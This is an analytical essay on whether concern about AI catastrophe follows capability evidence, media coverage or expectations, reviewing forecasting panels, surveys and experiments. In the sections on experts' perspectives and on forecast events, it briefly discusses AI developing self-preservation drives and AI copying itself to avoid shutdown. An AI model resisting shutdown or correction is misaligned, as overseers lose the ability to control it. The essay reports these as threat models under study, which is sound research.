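Rapid progress also raises experts' hopes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes LEAP's next wave, in which the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. One impressive result could therefore raise an expert's catastrophe probability and also make them less willing to slow AI down. The evidence explanation makes a clear prediction about the probability, but not about whether the expert will want to slow AI down.

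### Are three futures enough?

LEAP's scenarios have drawn criticism since the panel's first wave in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves about half for moderate progress. One critic objected that panellists had to choose among these three scenarios and could not answer "none of these", which left no option for someone who expected AI to stall. Even the slow scenario looked ambitious to this critic, since it included household robots that can make coffee and AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. Calling so much progress "slow" might also have raised everyone's expectations.

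A member of the LEAP team replied that respondents choose the scenario that matches best, so "slow" also covers anything slower and "rapid" anything faster. More scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes. The team had also heard the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened.

This defence is reasonable, and events have supported it more than the criticism. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems. In 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, which top forecasters had given only a 5% chance that summer, according to Astral Codex Ten. But the defence creates a problem with the "rapid" scenario. If "rapid" covers everything faster, it includes both AI that just about matches the best humans and AI that far surpasses them. An expert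 who thinks the first is fairly safe and the second is deadly has to give a single number for both, so the 10% may not show the distinction that matters most to them.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, points out a different problem. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, not how likely rapid progress was. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, should answer 36% (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too.

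The institute corrected its report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It defended the question by saying that it can check the answers in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. It also argued that none of the report's main findings depends on this question, which titotal accepted as a fair point. The error doesn't affect the catastrophe forecasts from the ninth wave, which were ordinary probabilities. But LEAP's 23% doesn't reliably measure how likely experts thought rapid progress was, so the 20% in the worked example is only an illustration.

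### Do people change their minds as they said they would?

In probability theory, supposing that something is true and learning that it is true should have the same effect on a consistent person's estimates. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) tested this with students at Princeton. In one experiment, students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won, or had lost, a particular swing state in the 1992 presidential election. Students with no other information gave an average of 0.51. Those who supposed that Clinton got the same result in another state gave 0.53, and those who watched the experimenter look up the other state's real result gave 0.64.

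If AI experts behave like these students, their conditional forecasts understate how much real results will change their views. That would support the evidence explanation, but it would make the forecasts a poor guide to the size of the change. The experiment had only 20 students in each group, and guessing old election results is very different from forecasting epidemics professionally. In two other experiments, with decks of cards, students who supposed something was true gave almost the same average answers as students who learned it was true, though those who learned it were more accurate.

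A better test is to question real forecasters again after a real result. In 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with AI models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the outcome. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those without it to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

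Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is good evidence for the view that concern follows evidence of what AI can do, because the same people became less concerned after learning that AI was less capable than they had thought. However, the effect was modest, and the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then, which may have caused some of the changes.

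The forecasters said they would respond to stronger results too. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimate would roughly double in response to a fivefold improvement in novices' success, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

The starting figure of 0.3% is harder to explain. It is the same as the baseline in the study by Williams and colleagues, whose experts had said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. AI had done so months before this second group of forecasters gave their estimates. The groups were different. The second question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage, but that should have made the figure higher. Perhaps many of the forecasters hadn't heard about the virology result, or they trusted the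 safeguards. Others may have decided, once AI had passed the test, that the test meant less than they had thought. That can be sensible, but if people decide this after every result, no result will raise their concern. The matching medians could also be partly a coincidence, because the middle half of the second group's estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

Capability evidence can also conflict. The laboratory trial detected no benefit from AI, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models enabled people with limited training in biology to perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. The second result will alarm people who think knowledge is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, while the first will reassure those who think the obstacle is laboratory skill.

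Neither result existed when governments first took up biological risk. It featured at the international AI safety summits in Britain in 2023 and South Korea in 2024, and emerging laws began to refer to it. Yet *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review, concluded that the available studies did not support the popular concerns about AI and biological risk. The o3 model matched the virologists about four months later. Officials addressing biological risk were either responding to something other than measured capability or anticipating a capability that nobody had yet demonstrated.

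## The view that concern follows media attention

Few people have read an evaluation of what an AI model can do. Most, including most ministers and chief executives, learn about AI risk from headlines, open letters, public talks and posts by researchers who have quit their jobs. According to the media explanation, their concern should therefore follow media coverage, whether or not the technology has changed. This could explain why officials took up biological risk before anyone had shown that AI made it worse.

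The events of 2023 fit this account well. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by prominent scientists and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the statement in a speech to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount. *Big bang, low bar* adds that the question of extinction risk also reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. But OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, so the view that concern follows capability evidence can also explain these events.

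Similar warnings have also received very different amounts of attention. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, his post criticising its approach to safety drew 6.1 million views, whereas Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026 drew more than 100 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, argues that the warning's reach and the political mood changed more than the argument did. But AI had also become much more capable by then, which may have made the later warning more believable.

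### Four ways coverage could raise concern

Agenda-setting means that the more often an issue appears in the news, the more important it seems to people, as Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) explain in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. In the rough formula for worry, coverage raises *a*, how much the subject is on someone's mind, so it should affect how people rank their worries and whether they support new laws more than how probable they think a catastrophe is.

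Journalists frame a story by choosing which side of it to present, and that choice affects which harm comes to mind. They could report the same new model as a threat to jobs, a tool for fraudsters or a step towards machines that nobody controls. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) summarises an article that identifies several competing narratives about AI. One warns of systems beyond human control, another concentrates on present harms such as deepfakes, and another says that the risks are minimal and the benefits of rapid development outweigh them. More coverage could therefore make people less worried about extinction, if most of it uses frames other than loss of control.

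Availability, the tendency to judge easily remembered events more probable, would raise P(D) itself. Its effect should be strongest for harms with memorable victims, such as a family tricked by a cloned voice. Human extinction has no past cases to remember, so coverage of it has to rely on imagined scenarios and comparisons with nuclear war.

Social proof is the use of other people's beliefs as evidence. If a Nobel laureate is worried about AI, it's reasonable for a legislator to become more worried too. But it's a mistake to count opinions that depend on one another as if they were independent. Suppose 100 people sign a letter, but only ten have studied the question and the other 90 trust those ten. The letter then gives a legislator ten independent expert judgements rather than 100. Respected voices can also lower concern. *Big bang, low bar* describes an editorial in the journal Nature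 that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and discuss present risks instead.

These effects can reinforce one another. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people repeat a claim because they keep hearing it, and each repetition makes it seem more plausible. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the reaction to Coxon's post is poor evidence either that AI is dangerous or that the fear is baseless.

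### Counting stories about AI risk

Coverage of AI grew after ChatGPT's launch, and a larger share of it mentioned danger. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles about AI that 18 popular English-language news sites published in the six months before the launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They used software to label the situations described in each sentence about AI, such as a warning, a crime or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

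Before the launch, about 50 articles a month contained language about danger (37.7% of 132). Afterwards, about 377 did (44.8% of 842), or seven and a half times as many. Nearly all of the increase came from growth in AI coverage as a whole, which is the kind of change that agenda-setting requires.

The framing also changed somewhat. Two members of the team read 400 of the danger-related sentences and found that the share presenting AI as the source of the danger had risen from about a third to about two-thirds. Much of the increase concerned particular abuses, such as fraud, but vague or very broad threats from AI also became about twice as common. Google Search, which the team used to find the articles, may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth. The sample also leaves out sites that require a subscription, including The New York Times and The Washington Post, which many leaders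 read.

Allaham and colleagues looked more closely at which harms the news covers. They gathered 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described effects of AI, summarise the negative effects, and sort them into seven categories of risk. Its sorting agreed well with the researchers' own classification of a sample of 300. The final collection contained 36,793 negative effects from 12,385 articles.

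In the American articles, 37.3% mentioned social, economic or environmental harm and 31.1% mentioned malicious use. Another 20.0% mentioned failures or limitations of AI systems, a category that covers everything from unreliable chatbots to extinction. Within this category, right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that might cause mass harm or escape human control, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on AI that doesn't work well enough. The number of articles in a category therefore doesn't show which danger readers were told about. The study also combines almost three years of coverage, so its totals don't show whether stories about extinction became more common.

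Other studies suggest that extinction has been a minor theme. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), human coders classified Swedish articles by the kind of risk they discussed. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased most and those about long-term risks increased modestly, but most articles made no central argument about risk. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American newspapers were generally cautious about AI and emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. A review of 30 earlier studies, cited in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found that coverage was largely positive.

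If framing determines what people fear, readers of this coverage should worry mainly about misuse, misinformation and jobs. These were also the most common worries in the University College London survey, where few researchers named extinction. This supports the media explanation, but researchers can already see misuse and misinformation for themselves, so they would probably give the same answers even if they never read the news.

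The longest-running count comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups reports of the same event. It then looks for events in which AI caused harm (incidents) or plausibly could (hazards). By December 2026 it had recorded about 19,500 incidents and hazards. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reports that AI incidents have received more media attention over time but have fallen as a share of all AI news. According to a talk at AAAI (2026), a scientific conference, OECD's data had earlier shown a stable share.

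If people respond to the number of stories about harm, concern about AI should have risen, but if they respond to the balance between bad news and good, it should have stayed level or fallen. Researchers testing the media explanation need to choose between these measures before looking at the survey results, because otherwise they could make one of them fit almost any trend. They also need to count themes separately, since attention moves between them. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and finds that the share of coverage rose for some and fell for others.

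### Testing headlines on 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested the effect of coverage in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. All were members of the public, and nobody took part twice.

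Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that style would not differ between groups. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause existential and immediate harms. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely these harms were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

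The table shows the reported effects of the existential-risk headlines. A positive number means people who read the headlines gave higher ratings. The last column gives p-values, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
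| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
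| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people slightly more concerned about existential harm. Concern rose by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale it rose by about 3% of the range, and that increase could easily have been due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

The capability ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone who learned that experts think AI might be able to wipe out humanity could give a higher rating without thinking that it will. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that the question mixed different judgements, so they added separate questions on likelihood and impact. The effect on capability ratings is therefore only weak evidence that headlines make people think catastrophe is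 more likely.

Reading about existential risk did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms. Only in the second experiment did people who had read about it think immediate harms would have less impact. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. In that experiment, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

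These results bear on a long-running complaint that extinction warnings distract from more immediate problems. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) repeats the argument of Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two critics of the technology industry, that talk of superintelligence diverts the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that individuals can start worrying about one risk without worrying less about another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that institutions may be different because their funding, expertise and regulatory attention are limited. A committee that spends a day on extinction can't spend the same day on biased hiring software. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviewed the case that extinction warnings are a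 distraction and found it largely unsupported, since attention to immediate concerns had sometimes grown alongside discussion of existential risk.

The main weakness of the experiments as a test of the media explanation is that they added little to the AI coverage people had already seen. By 2024, everyone in the control group had lived through more than a year of heavy AI coverage. The experiments measured the effect of five more headlines in one sitting, which could be far smaller than the effect of all the earlier coverage. Repeated coverage might add up, or people might stop noticing it.

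### A public talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience at their own public event. Soares, whose organisation has long warned about AI, spoke for 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after.

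*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that participants' mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The question came from AI Impacts, but Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers. Participants chose one of seven ranges, and the mean is calculated from the midpoints of those ranges. The median rose by only one range, from 50% to 70%. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one.

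The starting figure of 50.5% is almost no guide to the views of the public or of experts, because people who attend an evening event about a book with that title are likely to be worried already. The figure is about three times the mean of 16.2% that AI researchers gave to the original question in 2023.

The change in estimates is more informative because it compares each person with themselves. An unusually worried audience would start with high estimates, but that alone would not make its members raise them an hour later. Self-selection still limits who the result applies to. People who chose to attend may have been easier to persuade than those who stayed at home, and a sceptical audience might have raised its estimates less or even lowered them.

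The lack of a control group also makes it hard to tell what caused the change. People may have been convinced by the arguments, felt some pressure to agree with the speaker (although the surveys were anonymous), or simply reconsidered when they saw the question again. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if many of them left unconvinced, the average change was smaller than it appears. Soares also had an interest in the result, as both the speaker and an author of the study. The study would have resolved most of these doubts if it had randomly assigned half of the would-be attendees to a talk on another subject and surveyed everyone again a month later.

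People who knew less about the arguments beforehand were more likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard or read only a little about them, nine raised their estimates, compared with seven of the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten who described their familiarity as "expert level" gave a higher estimate, and two gave a lower one. Starting estimates did not differ significantly with familiarity, so higher starting estimates alone do not explain why none of those ten raised theirs.

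Those ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if each of them had the same 22% chance of moving up as people in the group just below them, there would be about an 8% chance that none of them did. They also described themselves as experts in arguments about AI risk, which doesn't necessarily make them experts in AI. Participants rated their familiarity only after the event, when someone who had just changed their mind might have been less inclined to choose the top category.

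### Why experts may react differently

The usual objection to the media explanation is that experts don't need journalists to tell them about AI, because people who train models can check headlines against their own experience. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites research finding that people who understood AI less were more susceptible to negative media framing, which fits the pattern at Harvard. The best way to find out whether media coverage influences experts is to test them directly, as Field did by giving short readings to 111 of them.

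But experts have first-hand knowledge of only part of the question. Training image-recognition systems teaches a researcher a lot about how models fail, but little about whether governments would respond in time or whether humanity could recover from a loss of control. On these subjects, a machine-learning researcher may know hardly more than a well-read member of the public. Social proof might even influence researchers more than it influences the public, because the people giving warnings in the news are often their colleagues or former teachers.

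Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Kestin and Soares set out to recruit leaders, so their results don't show how a minister or an executive would react. Leaders have advisers and briefings, which should make them less dependent on headlines than the public is. But voters and customers follow the news, which gives leaders a reason to follow it that researchers lack. A politician might therefore call for new rules after a wave of coverage because the public is alarmed, even if the politician's own estimate of the danger hasn't changed. A survey of policy preferences would record this as increased concern.

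The hardest problem for the media explanation is reverse causation, because much of the coverage reports that experts and leaders are worried. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, CNN (2023) reported that industry leaders were "frantically sounding the alarm", a story that would not have existed without their concern. Such coverage seems to be common. Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's launch, articles contained more reported statements and more references to people in positions of power, and warning language became up to three times as common in sentences about AI.

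Even counts of AI incidents include some of this concern. On 1 December 2026, the OECD's monitor listed two official warnings as hazards. One came from Denmark's central bank, about cyberattacks and market risks, and the other from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, about encryption. In both cases, the press had reported officials' worries, and in the British case no breach had happened. If researchers compared the monitor's monthly totals with a survey of officials, they would partly be comparing officials' concern with itself, and would find a correlation even if press coverage had not influenced any official.

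Media coverage can also be both a result and a cause of concern in a single episode. The scientists who signed the statement in May 2023 were presumably worried before the press reported it, while some leaders may have become worried because they read the coverage. Coverage would then explain those leaders' concern but not the scientists', and a survey that combined the two groups would hide the difference.

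### Who benefits from alarm, and who from reassurance

Bareis and colleagues argue that influential technology figures and some academics spread alarmist claims about AI's capabilities and gain attention, political power and investment by doing so, which they call "strategic opportunism". They reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold but poorly supported claims. This is evidence about the quality of the arguments, but not about people's motives for making them.

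The same suspicion arose in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning. Axios reported that many people called his post either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Frightening claims can advertise how powerful a product is, but telling investors that your company has no plan for controlling its future products would be a risky way to attract them. Commercial interest also can't explain why people with nothing to sell give similar warnings. Lichtenberg notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks.

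News organisations benefit from alarm too. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes the writer Matthew Hutson as saying that people engage more with threatening news than with good news. This would give editors a reason to prefer frightening stories even if no one in the AI industry promoted them.

The argument about interests applies equally to people who play down fears of AI. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) dismissed exaggerated fears of generative AI as a "tech panic" and urged policymakers to pause new rules aimed at it. Companies that sell AI would benefit from such a pause, and they also have considerable influence over the news. Nielsen (2024), a professor of political communication, says that industry sources tend to lead AI coverage and that journalists often accept their claims about the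 technology. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

A person's interests are a reason to check their claims more carefully, but they don't show that the claims are false or that anyone believed them. If campaigners were trying to create alarm about extinction, they had achieved little by late 2025. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public engagement with AI policy, concluded that messages about existential risk had not led to sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern.

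## The view that concern follows expectations about the future

People can read the same headlines, try the same AI models and still disagree about how worrying AI is, because they expect different things to happen next. That would explain why LeCun and Yampolskiy, who agree about the current state of the technology, give such different estimates of the danger.

Expectations about the future are also a reasonable basis for concern, because most of the disasters that worry experts would involve AI systems that don't exist yet. The abilities of today's systems are only limited evidence of what those systems could do.

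Explaining concern about AI by expectations about the future can easily become circular. A catastrophe probability is itself an expectation, so saying that people give a high one because they expect a catastrophe explains nothing. Researchers have to measure other expectations separately, such as when AI will reach a given level of capability or how well society will respond, and check whether these account for differences in concern.

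### Agreeing about today's AI

In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to the American public and to its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 10,980 US adults, whom the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed online, and 1,334 employees in an internal poll. In one part of the survey, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for that. The tasks ranged from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery.

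The two groups gave similar answers about the present, at least for the more complex tasks, but very different answers about the next few years. The figures on running a scientific study come from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian article about the survey.

| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | about 25% | about 25% |
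| AI will be able to do this by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers only) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% (workers only) | over 50% |

People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and this relationship was very similar among US workers and Anthropic staff. Staff expected far more unemployment because they expected AI to do far more. Most of them thought the US rate would exceed 12% in 2030, while most US workers expected 8% or less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the survey. The rate at the time was 4.2%.

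This is good evidence for the expectations explanation, at least for jobs. The groups roughly agreed on the consequences of a given level of capability but disagreed about the probability of reaching it, which is P(c) in the earlier formula.

The survey has some weaknesses. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, reports that between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and that the researchers left these people out. Counting them lowers the share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Morning Consult also drew its sample from people who had signed up for online surveys, which excludes adults who don't use the internet.

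Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells AI and its value depends heavily on what people think AI will be able to do. Its staff may believe in the product they build, or they may hesitate to express doubts in a poll run by their employer. The 91% figure is therefore much better evidence of how widely staff share the belief than of whether it is correct.

The survey measured what people expect, not how much they fear a catastrophe. Someone can expect a Nobel-level discovery without being worried by it, since it could be a cure for cancer. Staff expected high unemployment, yet 95% of them thought Anthropic's workforce would grow within a year, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

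People who expect more from AI can be less worried about it. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) links survey answers from users of its AI model, Claude, to records of how they use it. Those who used Claude in the most automated way expected AI to take on more of their tasks over the next year, but were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year* reports that only 10% of the roughly 9,700 participants thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. Participants worried more about their junior colleagues. So people who believe AI will do more work can forecast higher national unemployment without worrying more about themselves.

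Pew Research Center surveys of AI experts and US adults show a similar pattern. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, described a "night and day" gap between an increasingly apprehensive public and very optimistic AI insiders to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. If concern simply rose with expected capability, the insiders should have been more worried than the public, so what people expect to result from that capability must also matter.

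### Tools and agents

Some expectations about how AI will behave seem to go together. Field asked AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements. Experts who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" perspective.

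The opposing perspective, "AI as uncontrollable agent", is that sufficiently advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Average agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI was 1.3 on a five-point scale among the few safety researchers in the sample and 2.9 among academics.

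These perspectives are sets of correlated answers, and many experts don't fit neatly into either. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is a reasonable position. Both statements are close to measures of concern, so using them to explain concern is partly circular. They also correlate with beliefs about whether AI will have its own goals and whether people will be able to switch it off, which is more informative.

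Field also tested how well the experts knew the ideas behind the warnings. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. (Field's abstract describes the 21% as everyone who had heard of the term, but the detailed results contradict this.) Another was scalable oversight, ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of the experts who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

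Field suggests that some experts are unconcerned because they don't know the research, and that better teaching of the basic concepts might change their minds. This is possible, but the correlation between familiarity and concern doesn't establish it. People who were already worried may have sought out research on the danger. Or a third factor may have caused both, since someone who joins a community of safety researchers will pick up its vocabulary and perhaps its level of worry.

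The same reasoning could support the opposite conclusion. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with machine-learning and engineering concepts, so a sceptic could say that they worry because they don't understand how AI systems work. Neither correlation can show which explanation is right. The link between familiarity and concern is also fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers.

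Because the sample is so small, a handful of safety researchers who know the terms well and are very worried could have produced much of that correlation. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field carried out the project. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that about 10% responded, so experts with an interest in AI safety may well be overrepresented.

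Field's randomised experiment tested whether reading about the arguments on AI risk raises experts' concern. The readings included an ordinary news article and three warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook; an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general; and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. After the readings, the experts' answers shifted slightly towards more concern, but the shift was small enough to be due to chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario and the news article had similar effects.

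Field takes this as a sign that the experts' worldviews are hard to change. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. In Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments, headlines about existential risk raised the public's ratings by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Field's experiment was probably too small to detect an effect of that size, so a modest effect remains possible. Its results still make it unlikely that a short passage would turn many sceptical experts into worried ones.

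### Eight weeks of argument

Perhaps five minutes of reading is too short. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration in which the Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to persuade one another. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, and had them debate from April to May 2023. Before the project began, they asked the sceptics to read some of the main arguments for worrying about AI. Participants then argued on an online forum and had a one-to-one call with an opponent every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

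The debate hardly changed either group's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so a simple misunderstanding can't explain why they still disagreed.

These sceptics had learned the arguments and it made almost no difference, which is a problem for the idea that sceptics just haven't learned them. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen people who still put the chance of extinction below 1% after an earlier forecasting tournament on the same subject. They may have been harder to persuade than a typical machine-learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence.

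Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public responded after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because the public response made a slowdown in AI research seem more likely. So public attention to AI risk lowered some people's estimates by making them think society was more likely to deal with the danger, whereas the simplest version of the media explanation predicts that attention raises them.

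Rosenberg and colleagues collected forecasts on 37 events that might change participants' minds, 36 of them due to be settled by 2030, and ranked each by how much learning the outcome would change a person's risk estimate on average. They give the example of someone who puts the risk at 20% and gives a dangerous capability a 35% chance of appearing by 2030. This person would raise the estimate to 28% if it appeared and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. The two answers are consistent with the original estimate:

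0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

An event is most informative if it is reasonably likely and would change the estimate a lot. The ranking used a logarithmic scale, on which going from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than going from 15% to 18%. The table shows the median answers for some of the most informative events, along with one about mathematics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
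|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Progress towards technologies that could cause extinction | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
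| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Each number is a separate median, so the figures in a row needn't fit together as one person's beliefs would.

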